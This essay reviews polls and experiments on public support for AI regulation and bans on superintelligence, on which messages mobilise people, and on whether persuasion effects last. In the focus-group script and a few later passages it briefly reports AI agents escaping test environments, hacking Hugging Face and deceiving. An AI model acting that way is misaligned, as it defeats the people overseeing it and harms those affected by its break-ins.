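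Almost everyone can agree to be careful, but "strict government regulations" puts the government in charge, and the second poll paired that phrase with a specific harm. Opponents of a campaign for a ban would likely use something like the second wording, so the 43% may be a better guide to how voters would respond than the 8 in 10.

Fox News also asked who should oversee AI. Among respondents, 28% chose the industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. So about 6 in 10 chose some part of government, but a national ban would have to come from Congress, which only about a quarter preferred.

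### Which binding rules people prefer

People prefer compulsory rules to voluntary ones. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% chose required government review of advanced models over voluntary review, which 22% chose. Respondents also preferred standards set by government to standards set by companies, by 62% to 24%. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50%.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment in seven countries, found a 12-point preference for safety over innovation. That was about four times as large as the preference for governments over companies, or for international over national rules. Even the less popular features got average ratings above the midpoint of the scale. People therefore care more about what a regulation is for than about who runs it, and few seem ready to reject one because they dislike the institution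 in charge.

The results are less encouraging for a treaty. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and people in China preferred national rules. A treaty on superintelligence would do little without the US and China, the two leading AI powers. However, people who prefer national rules may still support a treaty, and the experiment covered AI in workplaces, policing and warfare rather than superintelligence. The preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, which is probably the closest of the three to superintelligence because one country's decisions can endanger others.

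*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) found more enthusiasm for international oversight among Americans. The researchers surveyed 2,000 US adults for the research organisation RAND in March and April 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 48% gave it a 10. When asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents who named an institution chose a partnership most often, either between several countries or between government and business.

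They made these choices even though 72% also rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher, so wanting to beat China evidently doesn't rule out trusting an international body. People who rated monitoring as more important were also more likely to choose a multinational partnership. In a statistical model of the responses, each extra point on that rating multiplied the odds of choosing the partnership over "none of the above" by about 1.23, so the odds were nearly three times as high for someone who answered 10 as for someone who answered 5. This is a correlation, and persuading people that monitoring matters might not make them trust an international body.

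When asked who should run superhuman AI, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this answer as having no opinion, and for many respondents it probably was. But "nobody" wasn't an option, so people who thought nobody should run such systems had no other way to say so. The survey therefore can't measure support for not building superhuman AI.

The AI Policy Institute asked more directly about international cooperation and found that 55% of respondents, and 49% of Republicans, supported shared safety standards with other countries, while 26% of respondents were opposed. Overall support was much lower than the 77% for the treaty in the Maryland survey, even though a treaty with inspections is a stronger measure than shared standards. Part of the gap comes from the 19% who answered "not sure", since 68% of those who took a side were in favour.

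The arguments may explain some of the rest. The AI Policy Institute's respondents read that adversaries like China might continue without restrictions. Members of the treaty in the Maryland survey would press other countries to accept inspections, which at least partly answers that objection. Voters may be more willing to support a strict agreement that binds rivals than a loose one they expect only their own country to obey.

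### Sponsors and their questionnaires

Most of the groups that pay for these polls want AI regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), the president of government affairs at the AI Policy Network, which wants Congress to pass AI legislation, calls the institute's results "our polling." Data for Progress has polled with Guardrails Action, which campaigns for strong AI regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic*.

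Companies have at least as much at stake. The same article reports that political committees with ties to OpenAI and Anthropic had spent more than $55 million on the 2026 elections, supporting candidates of both parties. An industry group that wanted a poll to show low support for regulation could ask about "strict" rules and mention China, while a campaign that wanted high support could leave out the costs and ask whether companies should have to prove their products safe.

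A sponsor also chooses which results to emphasise. The AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll made news because 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Its 2026 report emphasises that voters prefer standards to a ban. The Future of Life Institute, whose headline includes the word "prohibition", combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it once it was safe. These figures can all be accurate and still give readers different ideas of what the public wants.

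Published questionnaires let readers check such claims. The AI Policy Institute did more than many sponsors by publishing its complete wording and results, and they reveal several problems with its own report:

- The report describes its central questions as presenting regulation "with the counterargument attached". The choices between standards, a ban and no regulation contain no arguments against any of them.
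- It claims that 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans accept a local data centre with guardrails. Those figures come from a choice between data centres with guardrails and data centres without them, so nobody could refuse. When refusal was an option, 44% and 54% chose guardrails.
- One heading claims that every oversight measure tested got more than 65% among Republicans. Government-led standards got 61%, and shared international standards got 49%.
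- The 84% who wanted Congress to address loss of control were agreeing with a statement that began by asserting a "serious risk" of it.

The wording also limits what we can learn from the report's test of question framing, because its eight questions described different policies. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59%, for government tests focused on national security, to 78%. A bill requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release had 71% support. The AI Policy Institute takes this range as evidence that support survives changes in wording. The report mentions split-sample experiments, in which random groups see different versions, but the published results don't show who saw which version or how large the groups were. Readers therefore can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the policy.

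According to the Los Angeles Times, a poll by the Associated Press and NORC found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The AI Policy Institute, a different kind of sponsor, got similar figures, so the wish for human control is unlikely to be a product of slanted questions. The preference for standards over a ban hasn't yet been confirmed in this way. It comes from a single poll, whose questions didn't mention that standards might fail or what voters would give up under a ban.

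## Does extinction persuade better than jobs, children or security?

Campaigns for restrictions on AI can focus on lost jobs, chatbots that harm children or AI-made weapons instead of extinction, and some people who worry about extinction think they should. Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025), in *AI in on the march*, describe a small movement split between campaigners focused on present harms and those focused on extinction risk. In two studies that compared these subjects, extinction did the least to make people want to act. Neither study shows which subject wins the most support for a pause or a ban.

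### The case against talking about extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues, who work at the Seismic Foundation, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, made this case in November 2025. They want more public pressure for rules on AI. Most people already favour strong rules, but they rank AI below war, climate change and unemployment as an important problem. When few voters care about an issue, lobbyists and officials influence it more than the public does. So the team looked for messages that would get people to sign petitions and contact their representatives, and they give three reasons why warnings of extinction won't.

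People avoid thinking about their own death. According to psychology's terror management theory, reminders of death make people defensive, so they hold on to what they already believe and play down or reject the message. By this account, people would notice a slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" but soon stop paying attention.

People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months is 8 times as large after a year and 64 times as large after two. Someone who sees the first doubling and expects the same increase every four months will guess 4 times and 7 times. Stories in which AI rapidly improves itself depend on this kind of growth, so they feel unrealistic.

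Finally, people engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, which psychologists call the self-reference effect. Parents can imagine losing a child more easily than they can imagine an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence of these effects for AI. The claim about death doesn't fit the existing experiments well. In the Oxford experiment, readers of the frightening article were a third as likely as the control group to give the risk the lowest rating, whereas a defensive reaction would have made that rating more common. The Future of Life Institute's *The psychology of existential risk* (2019) describes a preliminary study in which most people judged human extinction very bad and thought governments should invest in preventing it. Avoidance may matter more outside surveys, where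 people aren't paid to read an article and can scroll past it.

Nuclear war is a difficult case for the theory. Trippenbach and colleagues list *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, among the films that mobilised the public. They explain that its viewers knew about Hiroshima and many people still remembered the Second World War. That may explain why viewers could relate to the danger, but under the theory, a film about mass death should still have made them defensive.

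People also seem to doubt that AI will cause rapid job losses. In Menon and Zhang's experiment on job losses, only the most distant forecast significantly raised worry, so a campaign about jobs may also meet disbelief if it says the danger is close.

### Eighteen messages, ranked

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. They surveyed 1,063 US adults on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action, such as signing a petition. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the strongest and the weakest.

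| Theme | Place | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 1st | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | 2nd | People aged 65 and over, and women |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 3rd | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | 4th or 5th | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | 4th or 5th | People aged 35 to 44 |
| Extinction | 6th | People aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth |

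The abstract calls extinction the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second to last in most groups, and two themes did worse among the youngest adults.

The method, maximum difference scaling, measures how messages compare with one another. In its simplest form, each message gets a score:

score = (times chosen as strongest − times chosen as weakest) / times shown

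Respondents pick one "strongest" and one "weakest" message in each question, so the scores of all 18 messages average roughly zero. The scores show how the six themes compare with each other, but they don't measure whether any of them would lead people to contact their representatives. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action", but one theme has to rank last even if all six mobilize people.

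The random selection of messages makes the ranking fair, and each message appeared about 3,500 times, so chance is unlikely to explain large gaps. But respondents saw messages from every theme side by side, and the survey had no control group and didn't measure support for restrictions. Someone might find a message about jobs more compelling but still support a ban more after reading one about extinction.

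The survey also did not measure action. Respondents judged what would move them, and Graham and Coppock's work on self-reported attitude change gives reason to be wary of such judgements. A better test is to send different people different messages and count what they do. Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Tell don’t ask*, ran such a trial with the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. They randomised Facebook adverts seen by more than 350,000 people in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff to test whether urgent instructions or polite requests attracted more interest in local climate events, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). A campaign could compare adverts about jobs and extinction in the same way.

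Three messages per theme are also too few to show whether a theme did poorly because of its subject or because of how its messages were written. One mental-health message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, pulled down the average for its theme. People chose the other two as strongest about as often as weakest. Better-written extinction messages might also have done better.

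The message about weapons of mass destruction came third, which suggests that people don't reject every message about catastrophe. In the AI Impacts survey, an argument about AI speeding up the invention of deadly technologies also did comparatively well. People may find it easier to imagine a terrorist with a new weapon than an AI that seeks power. If so, a security message could convey high stakes without requiring people to believe in a hostile AI. Trippenbach and colleagues caution that fears about global security at the time probably raised the weapons message's score.

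Jobs was the winning theme, but people in the focus groups who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected the threat to their own job with political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain.

### A randomised trial in Britain

A trial by Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, addresses some of these problems. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes it as a preregistered, randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. On an index of how well each harm mobilised people, environmental harm scored 100, jobs 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

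The last figure in the post, "14/100", is probably relative to the highest-scoring harm, which scored exactly 100. Suppose the index measures the increase in willingness to act. Environmental messages would score 100 and extinction messages 14 if they raised willingness by 7 points and 1 point respectively, but also if they raised it by 70 and 10. The index alone therefore doesn't establish whether extinction messages had almost no effect or a large effect that environmental messages exceeded.

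More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, but the figure combines all the groups, so it doesn't show whether people who read about extinction signed less often. The Lab planned eight groups per country in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. If the Lab kept that number, each group had about 430 people, and two groups' signing rates would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant.

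A petition for "AI regulation" is also ambiguous in the same way as most of the polling, because people could sign it without accepting a pause. They could also sign without changing their minds about anything. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 UK adults, found that the British public already overwhelmingly favours more active regulation.

Still, extinction came last in both this trial and the American message test, which used different methods in different countries. That is reasonable evidence that a campaign looking for volunteers shouldn't open with extinction. The top theme differed between the two studies, partly because the American one had no environmental theme.

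Anger was the only emotion that predicted action in the British trial. In the Oxford experiment, people who felt more fear were more supportive of a pause. Both findings are correlations, but they suggest why warnings of extinction might persuade people to support a restriction while doing little to make them act. A data centre that raises people's electricity bills gives them a company to be angry with, whereas extinction is a future harm that may frighten them without making them angry.

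The post also compares PauseAI's largest protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected more than 1,800 signatures. The gap may have more to do with what people were asked to do than with the subject, because signing a petition is much easier than attending a protest, and the petition opposed one building that a local decision could stop.

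### Present problems first

A campaign doesn't have to choose one subject. In its July and August 2026 focus groups, Engagious tested a script that starts with familiar problems and works up to catastrophe. The firm recommends this order:

1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and privacy.
2. Emerging problems: OpenAI's agents escaping their test environment, hacking Hugging Face and engaging in deception.
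3. Future problems: people using AI to cause a catastrophe or gain control over others, and AI itself threatening humanity.
4. Government measures: safety tests by the Department of Energy, compulsory reports of incidents, a "kill switch", stricter export controls on AI chips, state laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

The argument for raising extinction alongside jobs and children is that listeners who agree with a speaker about jobs and children will trust the speaker about less familiar dangers. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments at the University of Zurich, headlines about extinction did not make people less worried about more immediate harms, which is some reassurance about combining the subjects.

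Conservatives grudgingly accepted government regulation after hearing about present problems and future risks. They distrusted bureaucracy and responded better to specific measures than to the general idea of "more regulation". Liberals also liked the specific measures, but some expected companies to ignore the rules or officials to enforce them badly.

Conservatives were also more worried about China and other countries getting AI chips and using them against the US. Some conservative men feared that if the US regulated itself, nothing would restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. For them, the security argument seems to favour a treaty, although campaigners usually expect fear of China to count against restrictions. This pattern is worth testing on a large sample, because the men who supported an agreement came from a few focus groups and could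 be only a handful of people.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script arguing against safety rules. Participants didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, or that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. An AI company would presumably pay for a more convincing script, so this is a weak test of how well the safety message would work against real opposition.

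Dial tests are good for finding where a script loses people. Engagious says in *We solve messaging challenges* that it tracks people's reactions to a message moment by moment, then uses them to find out why the message worked or failed. The firm learned this way that people who use AI don't accept that it makes *them* dumber, although they worry about children. A questionnaire might have shown only that the line did badly.

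But researchers can't use a focus group to estimate how much a message would change public opinion. The group is small, and its members can influence each other. If seven out of ten members find a script convincing, the share in the population they come from could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, even if they were a random sample and never spoke to each other. Engagious also doesn't report testing the steps in another order. Its recommended order may work because present problems come first, but a script that opened with the Hugging Face attack might have worked just as well.

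### Is the difference really about the subject?

Trippenbach and colleagues also compared Google searches for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation". Searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the CAIS statement came out but stayed very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press reported that a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, had died by suicide after conversations with a chatbot. The researchers take this as a sign that nearer harms get people interested in regulation.

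Those searches compare an event with a warning, so people might have paid more attention to Raine's death because it concerned a child or because it had already happened. When Engagious replaced a warning from company leaders with the Hugging Face attack, listeners found catastrophic risk much more plausible. If real events make the difference, campaigners can keep catastrophe in a briefing as long as they start with a real example.

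Trippenbach and colleagues' own theory supports the same conclusion. They cite the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In October 2025 few Americans could have given an example of AI agents escaping control. By the autumn of 2026 Americans had several, so the theory predicts that messages about losing control of AI will now do better than they did in that test.

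Nearly all of this research came before September 2026, when warnings of extinction became common in the news. The last Engagious group met on August 20. Since then, extinction may have become more familiar, or politicians' arguments may have made it more partisan. Testing the same 18 messages on a new sample would show whether extinction now ranks higher.

Even the earlier trend in concern about losing control of AI is uncertain. The LessWrong post says the Seismic Foundation found that this concern fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, cite its 2025 report as evidence that concern was steady at around 60%. Until someone explains the difference, campaigners shouldn't use the reported fall as evidence that extinction warnings have failed.

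### The best message depends on the policy

Someone who hears that AI will take their job may want wage insurance, retraining or a tax on companies that replace workers. None of these would stop anyone from building superintelligence. Suppose a jobs message raised support for compensating displaced workers by 8 points and support for a ban on superintelligence by 1, while an extinction message raised them by 1 and 4 points respectively. The jobs message would have almost twice the average effect, but the extinction message would be the better choice for a campaign for a ban.

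Research on automation suggests that people distinguish between policy responses to the same threat. Workers who face automation tend to support compensation but not necessarily social investment, such as education and training, according to studies cited in *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026). A warning may not raise support even for a policy that fits it. Menon and Zhang's forecasts of job losses didn't change support for limits on automation.

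Messages about the environment also seem to affect support for related policies. Brodeur and colleagues found that good news about AI's environmental impact raised support for subsidies for adopting AI technology and lowered support for environmental regulation of AI companies. They didn't test whether bad news about electricity use makes people want limits on superintelligence. It might not, because someone worried about electricity could be satisfied with a data centre that runs on solar power.

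The Oxford experiment comes closest to a direct test, because its frightening article produced the most support for a pause, while its hopeful article produced at least as much support for a federal agency as the frightening one did. But all of its articles were about catastrophe. No known experiment randomly assigns people to read about jobs, children or extinction and then asks all of them about both job protection and a ban on superintelligence.

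In response to this objection, Trippenbach and colleagues say they expect campaigns against nearer harms to produce rules that also reduce the larger danger. Outrage over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, and a regulator could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. They compare this with environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually became one political cause. They acknowledge that lawmakers might stop at something like an age limit for chatbots.

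The evidence is mixed on whether campaigns against narrower AI harms lead to rules on larger risks. Activists got cities such as San Francisco to ban facial recognition, but in Waging Nonviolence (2025) a member of Social Change Lab calls such victories "disparate and localized" and says they haven't grown into a movement against larger risks. California's legislature passed a law on companion chatbots in the same session as one requiring developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Concern about chatbots may have helped pass the second law, but the timing alone doesn't show that it did. The LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* accepts that the overlap between the two kinds of rules is the least proven part of its argument.

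Even if concern about nearer harms leads to broad safety rules, those rules would be standards. In the AI Policy Institute's forced choice, most voters preferred standards to a ban on more powerful AI. A successful campaign about children or jobs could therefore give voters the option they already prefer and leave them with less reason to support a ban. People who think good standards would prevent a catastrophe should welcome that, but those who think testing can't make superintelligence safe would still have to convince the public of this, and a message about jobs doesn't make that argument.

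## Do the effects last, and do they change what people do?

Public support helps a campaign for a ban only if it lasts until a legislature votes or an election is held, and if some supporters act on it. None of the known studies of extinction warnings followed up with its participants days or weeks later. In the Existential Risk Observatory's first study, Georgiadis could only cite earlier research in which about half of an effect persisted. Studies of other subjects suggest that half is a reasonable guess for the first month but probably much too high for the first year.

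### A month later, and ten months later

The most encouraging results come from newspaper opinion pieces. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) ran two randomised experiments with five op-eds and then surveyed the same people again. Right after reading, 65% to 70% of readers agreed with the op-ed's author, compared with 50% of the control group (NZ Herald). About half of that gap had closed after 10 days, but views changed little between day 10 and day 30 (World Economic Forum, 2018). A later note, *Errata*, lists ten corrections to the paper, but none changes a conclusion.

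Much less of the effect remained after a longer wait. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people discuss a UK policy question by text with an AI system or a person who tried to change their mind. The human persuaders included champion debaters and professional canvassers, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, so participants were briefed more thoroughly than they would be by a few headlines. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 of them re-rated their views, typically 10 months after the conversation. By then, 14% of the AI systems' original effect remained, compared with about 5% of the human persuaders'.

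The study closest to AI policy is about jobs. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. A randomly chosen group read a statement by an invented politician who predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. Reading it raised support for political intervention on AI and automation by 6.7 percentage points. A couple of months later, the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the same people and found no significant difference between those who had read a statement and those who hadn't.

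| Briefing | Immediate effect | Later effect | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Op-ed | 15 to 20 points | About half | 10 to 30 days |
| Statement on AI and jobs | 6.7 points | No significant difference | About two months |
| Conversation with a person | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5 to 10 months |
| Conversation with an AI system | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 5 to 10 months |

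The null result on jobs does not show that the effect disappeared. If each group returned at the same rate, a difference between two groups had to be about 5 points to be statistically significant. The follow-up would probably have detected the full 6.7-point effect but would usually have missed one half that size, so the effect may have faded no faster than that of the op-eds. In the meantime, Donald Trump had also won the US presidential election and Germany's government had fallen.

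Advertising may have longer-lasting effects. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports the effects of climate adverts, measured four times between 6 and 229 days after launch. On average, the odds of supporting investment in green energy were about 3.5 times as high in the treatment group as in the control group. If half the control group supported it, about 78% of the treatment group would. This result needs confirmation because the difference is bigger than the op-eds produced right after reading, and especially because these were quasi-experiments, which are weaker than fully randomised ones at ensuring that the groups match. A second treatment also had lasting effects on beliefs, but a third had none, probably because of a badly worded question.

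### Would a warning about AI fade in the same way?

The Existential Risk Observatory measured a 13-point rise in support for a government moratorium. About 6 points would be left after a month if the rise faded like the effect of the op-eds, and less than one point after ten months if it faded like the effect of the human persuaders.

Many people in the UK study probably already had an opinion on the policy and could drift back to it. Fewer people have a settled opinion on superintelligence, so the effect of a warning might last longer, because they have no earlier opinion to return to, or it might fade faster, because nothing else in their lives reminds them of it.

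A briefing's measured effect can also shrink, even if nobody forgets the briefing, because the comparison group hears similar warnings elsewhere. Suppose an experimenter had warned half of a sample about extinction in August 2026. By the end of September the other half would have heard similar warnings on the news, and the two groups might have given similar answers. The briefing would then have changed people's minds a month sooner than the news did, which is useful only if something important happened during that month.

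Re-interviewing people would also help to rule out demand effects, in which participants tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to explain an effect that lasts for months this way. But an effect that fades isn't necessarily a demand effect, because people can sincerely change their minds and then change them back.

### Why beliefs move more than policy views

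In the climate experiment in 27 countries, learning that scientists agree changed people's beliefs much more than their support for action. Two other climate studies found the same pattern and also measured donations. In one, *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, information about the scientific consensus changed beliefs in the short run, but it didn't make people more likely to think policy action was warranted or more willing to donate real money.

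In *Divergence between predicted and actual perception of climate information*, researchers randomly assigned climate sceptics to read either one of 60 newspaper articles on climate change or a control article. In the final sample of 935, belief that climate change is urgent rose by 0.23 standard deviations. An index that gave equal weight to beliefs, policy support, actions and a donation rose by only 0.072. If the index is a simple average, the other three outcomes rose by an average of about 0.02.

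One reason is that a policy view depends on several beliefs, and a factual message usually changes only one of them. A person who weighs up a pause on AI development might support it if

p × r × L > C

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe without a pause, *r* is the share of that risk a pause would remove, *L* is how bad the catastrophe would be and *C* is the cost of pausing. A warning that doubles *p* from 10% to 20% doubles the left side. But for someone who thinks China would simply carry on, *r* may be close to zero, and doubling *p* makes almost no difference. Few people reason this explicitly, but objections about enforcement and competition work in this way.

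People may also reject the information. In the consensus experiment, sceptics who received it thought scientists were *less* certain about climate change than the control group did. The researchers suggest that party loyalty may partly explain this, since Republican politicians tend to be sceptical too. American liberals and conservatives already differ in their concern about AI extinction, so a warning could meet similar resistance.

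The op-eds avoided much of this problem because they argued for a policy position instead of leaving readers to infer one from a fact. Several of the Observatory's news items did the same by calling for a pause.

### Thinking extinction likely without making it a priority

Even a lasting change in policy views may not affect how someone votes. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, conducted from May 29 to June 3. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

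According to the magazine, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI as an important issue. If that means they didn't put it in their top two, about 2% of voters thought extinction likely and also put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. Rounding makes both figures imprecise, but they suggest that expecting extinction had little to do with treating AI as a political priority.

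"Don't care" is too strong a description of these voters, because there are several sensible ways to hold both views:

- Each person could name only two issues, and someone who can't pay the rent may put AI third.
- They may expect extinction decades from now, after many more elections.
- They may think no politician could prevent it, or see no difference between the parties.
- They may have called extinction "likely" without having thought about it much before.

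Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger remains theoretical to voters until they see effects in their own lives. He compares it with abortion, where polls showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular but didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI a priority. If they are right, a briefing may prepare people to react to a crisis without changing their priorities beforehand, and a survey taken before the crisis would miss that effect.

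### AI in the 2026 midterms

The Argument's poll came before the summer's break-ins and September's warnings. Gizmodo reported that in polling from that spring, AI was already rising in importance faster than any other issue, although it still ranked 29th of 39.

By October, 44% of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the midterms, according to Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026). Pew let people call as many issues "very important" as they liked, so this result doesn't show that AI's importance had risen sevenfold since June. The shares for the 16 issues add up to 823%, which means the average voter chose about eight. AI came 11th, ahead of climate policy at 41% but far behind the economy at 84%. Among people who supported Democratic candidates, 54% called AI very important, compared with 34% of those who supported Republicans.

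Data centres made AI more of an election issue. In the same survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres near them, and 8% liked such leaders. In the November exit polls, more than half of voters said AI data centres were a major factor in their vote, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Some candidates, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio, had made data centres central to their campaigns.

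Even so, about nine in ten voters said the same of government corruption, and a similar share said it of the cost of living. When voters had to pick the most important issue, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). Most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. This shows that Republican candidates generally kept their party's voters despite that opposition, but it doesn't prove that those voters set the issue aside, because some of the candidates may have opposed data centres too.

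None of these election results measures concern about extinction. A voter who calls AI very important may be thinking of jobs, and one who votes against a data centre may be thinking of electricity bills. The midterms show that parts of AI policy can affect how people vote, but not that extinction warnings caused this effect.

### Intending to sign and signing

There is even less evidence about whether these messages change what people do. The Observatory asked only how likely people were to vote in a referendum. In the Oxford experiment, both frightening and hopeful articles made people more likely to seek information about AI risks. The Zurich article doesn't report how its headlines affected petition signing. No known experiment has counted letters to representatives or actual votes after an extinction warning.

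In a survey by Battiston and colleagues, almost 43% of respondents said they would sign one of three Change.org petitions about AI and automation, but only about 3% of the sample did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, so some people may have lost interest by then.

The pessimistic statement made people more likely to want politicians to intervene but had no significant effect on willingness to sign. An optimistic statement and a balanced one each lowered willingness to sign by about 3 points. The researchers couldn't match signatures on the website to the statements people had read, so they could measure only the effects on people's intention to sign.

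A direct request can get far more people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems spend about seven minutes trying to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if participants entered their name and email address on a separate website and submitted the form. Compared with a control group that discussed a neutral topic, the share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first study and 19.7 points higher in the second.

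The methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that got the most signatures. In the second study, giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight ways to raise support for a petition but the least effective at getting people to sign it. Facts still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the methods. Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the cause beforehand, while most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters.

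The researchers also found no correlation between a method's effect on opinion and its effect on signing. But they compared only 15 versions of the conversation in one study and eight in the other, so they could have missed a fairly strong correlation. The results for factual information and for prior supporters are stronger evidence that persuading people and getting them to act are different tasks.

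If AI policy works the same way, a campaign that wants people to write to lawmakers should start by asking those who already favour a ban. An article about extinction would be a better way to reach people who don't yet agree. ControlAI's 160,000 messages to lawmakers record real behaviour, but they may have come mainly from people who already agreed and mostly just needed to be asked.

Acting once doesn't necessarily lead people to act again. In the study with canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested appeals for Save the Children. Conversations with an AI system raised donations from a £1 bonus by about 21p, and those with canvassers by about 7p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The charity still had the original money, and a lawmaker would still have the original letter, so a short-lived effect can be enough for a single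 act, though it is less useful if the vote takes place a year later.

### Is public opinion the obstacle?

Some of this evidence suggests that campaigns for restrictions don't need to change many more minds. Majorities approve of conditional bans on superintelligence when pollsters describe them. In the focus groups for Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), participants backed all six proposed measures whether or not they feared a catastrophe. On this view, supporters already outnumber opponents but lack a reason to make legislators pay attention.

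Data for Progress's result for the Sanders and Casar bill, 68% in favour and 25% opposed, can illustrate the argument. If 2% of supporters and 8% of opponents would change their vote over the bill, a legislator who backed it would gain about 1.4% of voters and lose 2%. If a campaign raised support to 75% and changed nothing else, the gain would still be only 1.5%. But if it instead raised the share of existing supporters who would change their vote from 2% to 4%, the gain would be about 2.7%, more than the 2% lost.

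Campaigners disagree about whether extinction warnings can change what people do. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks higher awareness makes US or global regulation significantly more likely, while Trippenbach and colleagues argue that messaging centred on extinction has "not produced sustained mobilization". The Argument's poll supports the second view on priorities, since people who thought extinction likely were hardly more inclined than others to treat AI as a top issue.

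Public opinion could still become an obstacle if support is shallow. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, support for a ban on more powerful AI fell by two-thirds when respondents could choose safety standards instead, so persuasion may matter even when a majority already supports a restriction.

Battiston and colleagues also found that opinions on AI can move in either direction. Their optimistic statement lowered demand for government intervention by 2.6 points, entirely because people who had been pessimistic about AI and jobs changed their answers. Their pessimistic statement raised demand by 6.7 points, and a balanced one describing both benefits and harms raised it by 4. This suggests that some of the added support remains when people also hear about benefits, at least for "intervention" in general and for a few minutes.

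Opposition to data centres seems firmer. In CBS News polling earlier in 2026, more people expected a data centre to help local tax revenue than to hurt it, yet large majorities in the exit polls opposed having one in their community. Voters were apparently willing to give up a benefit they recognised. Pollsters have rarely asked people what they would give up for a ban on superintelligence.
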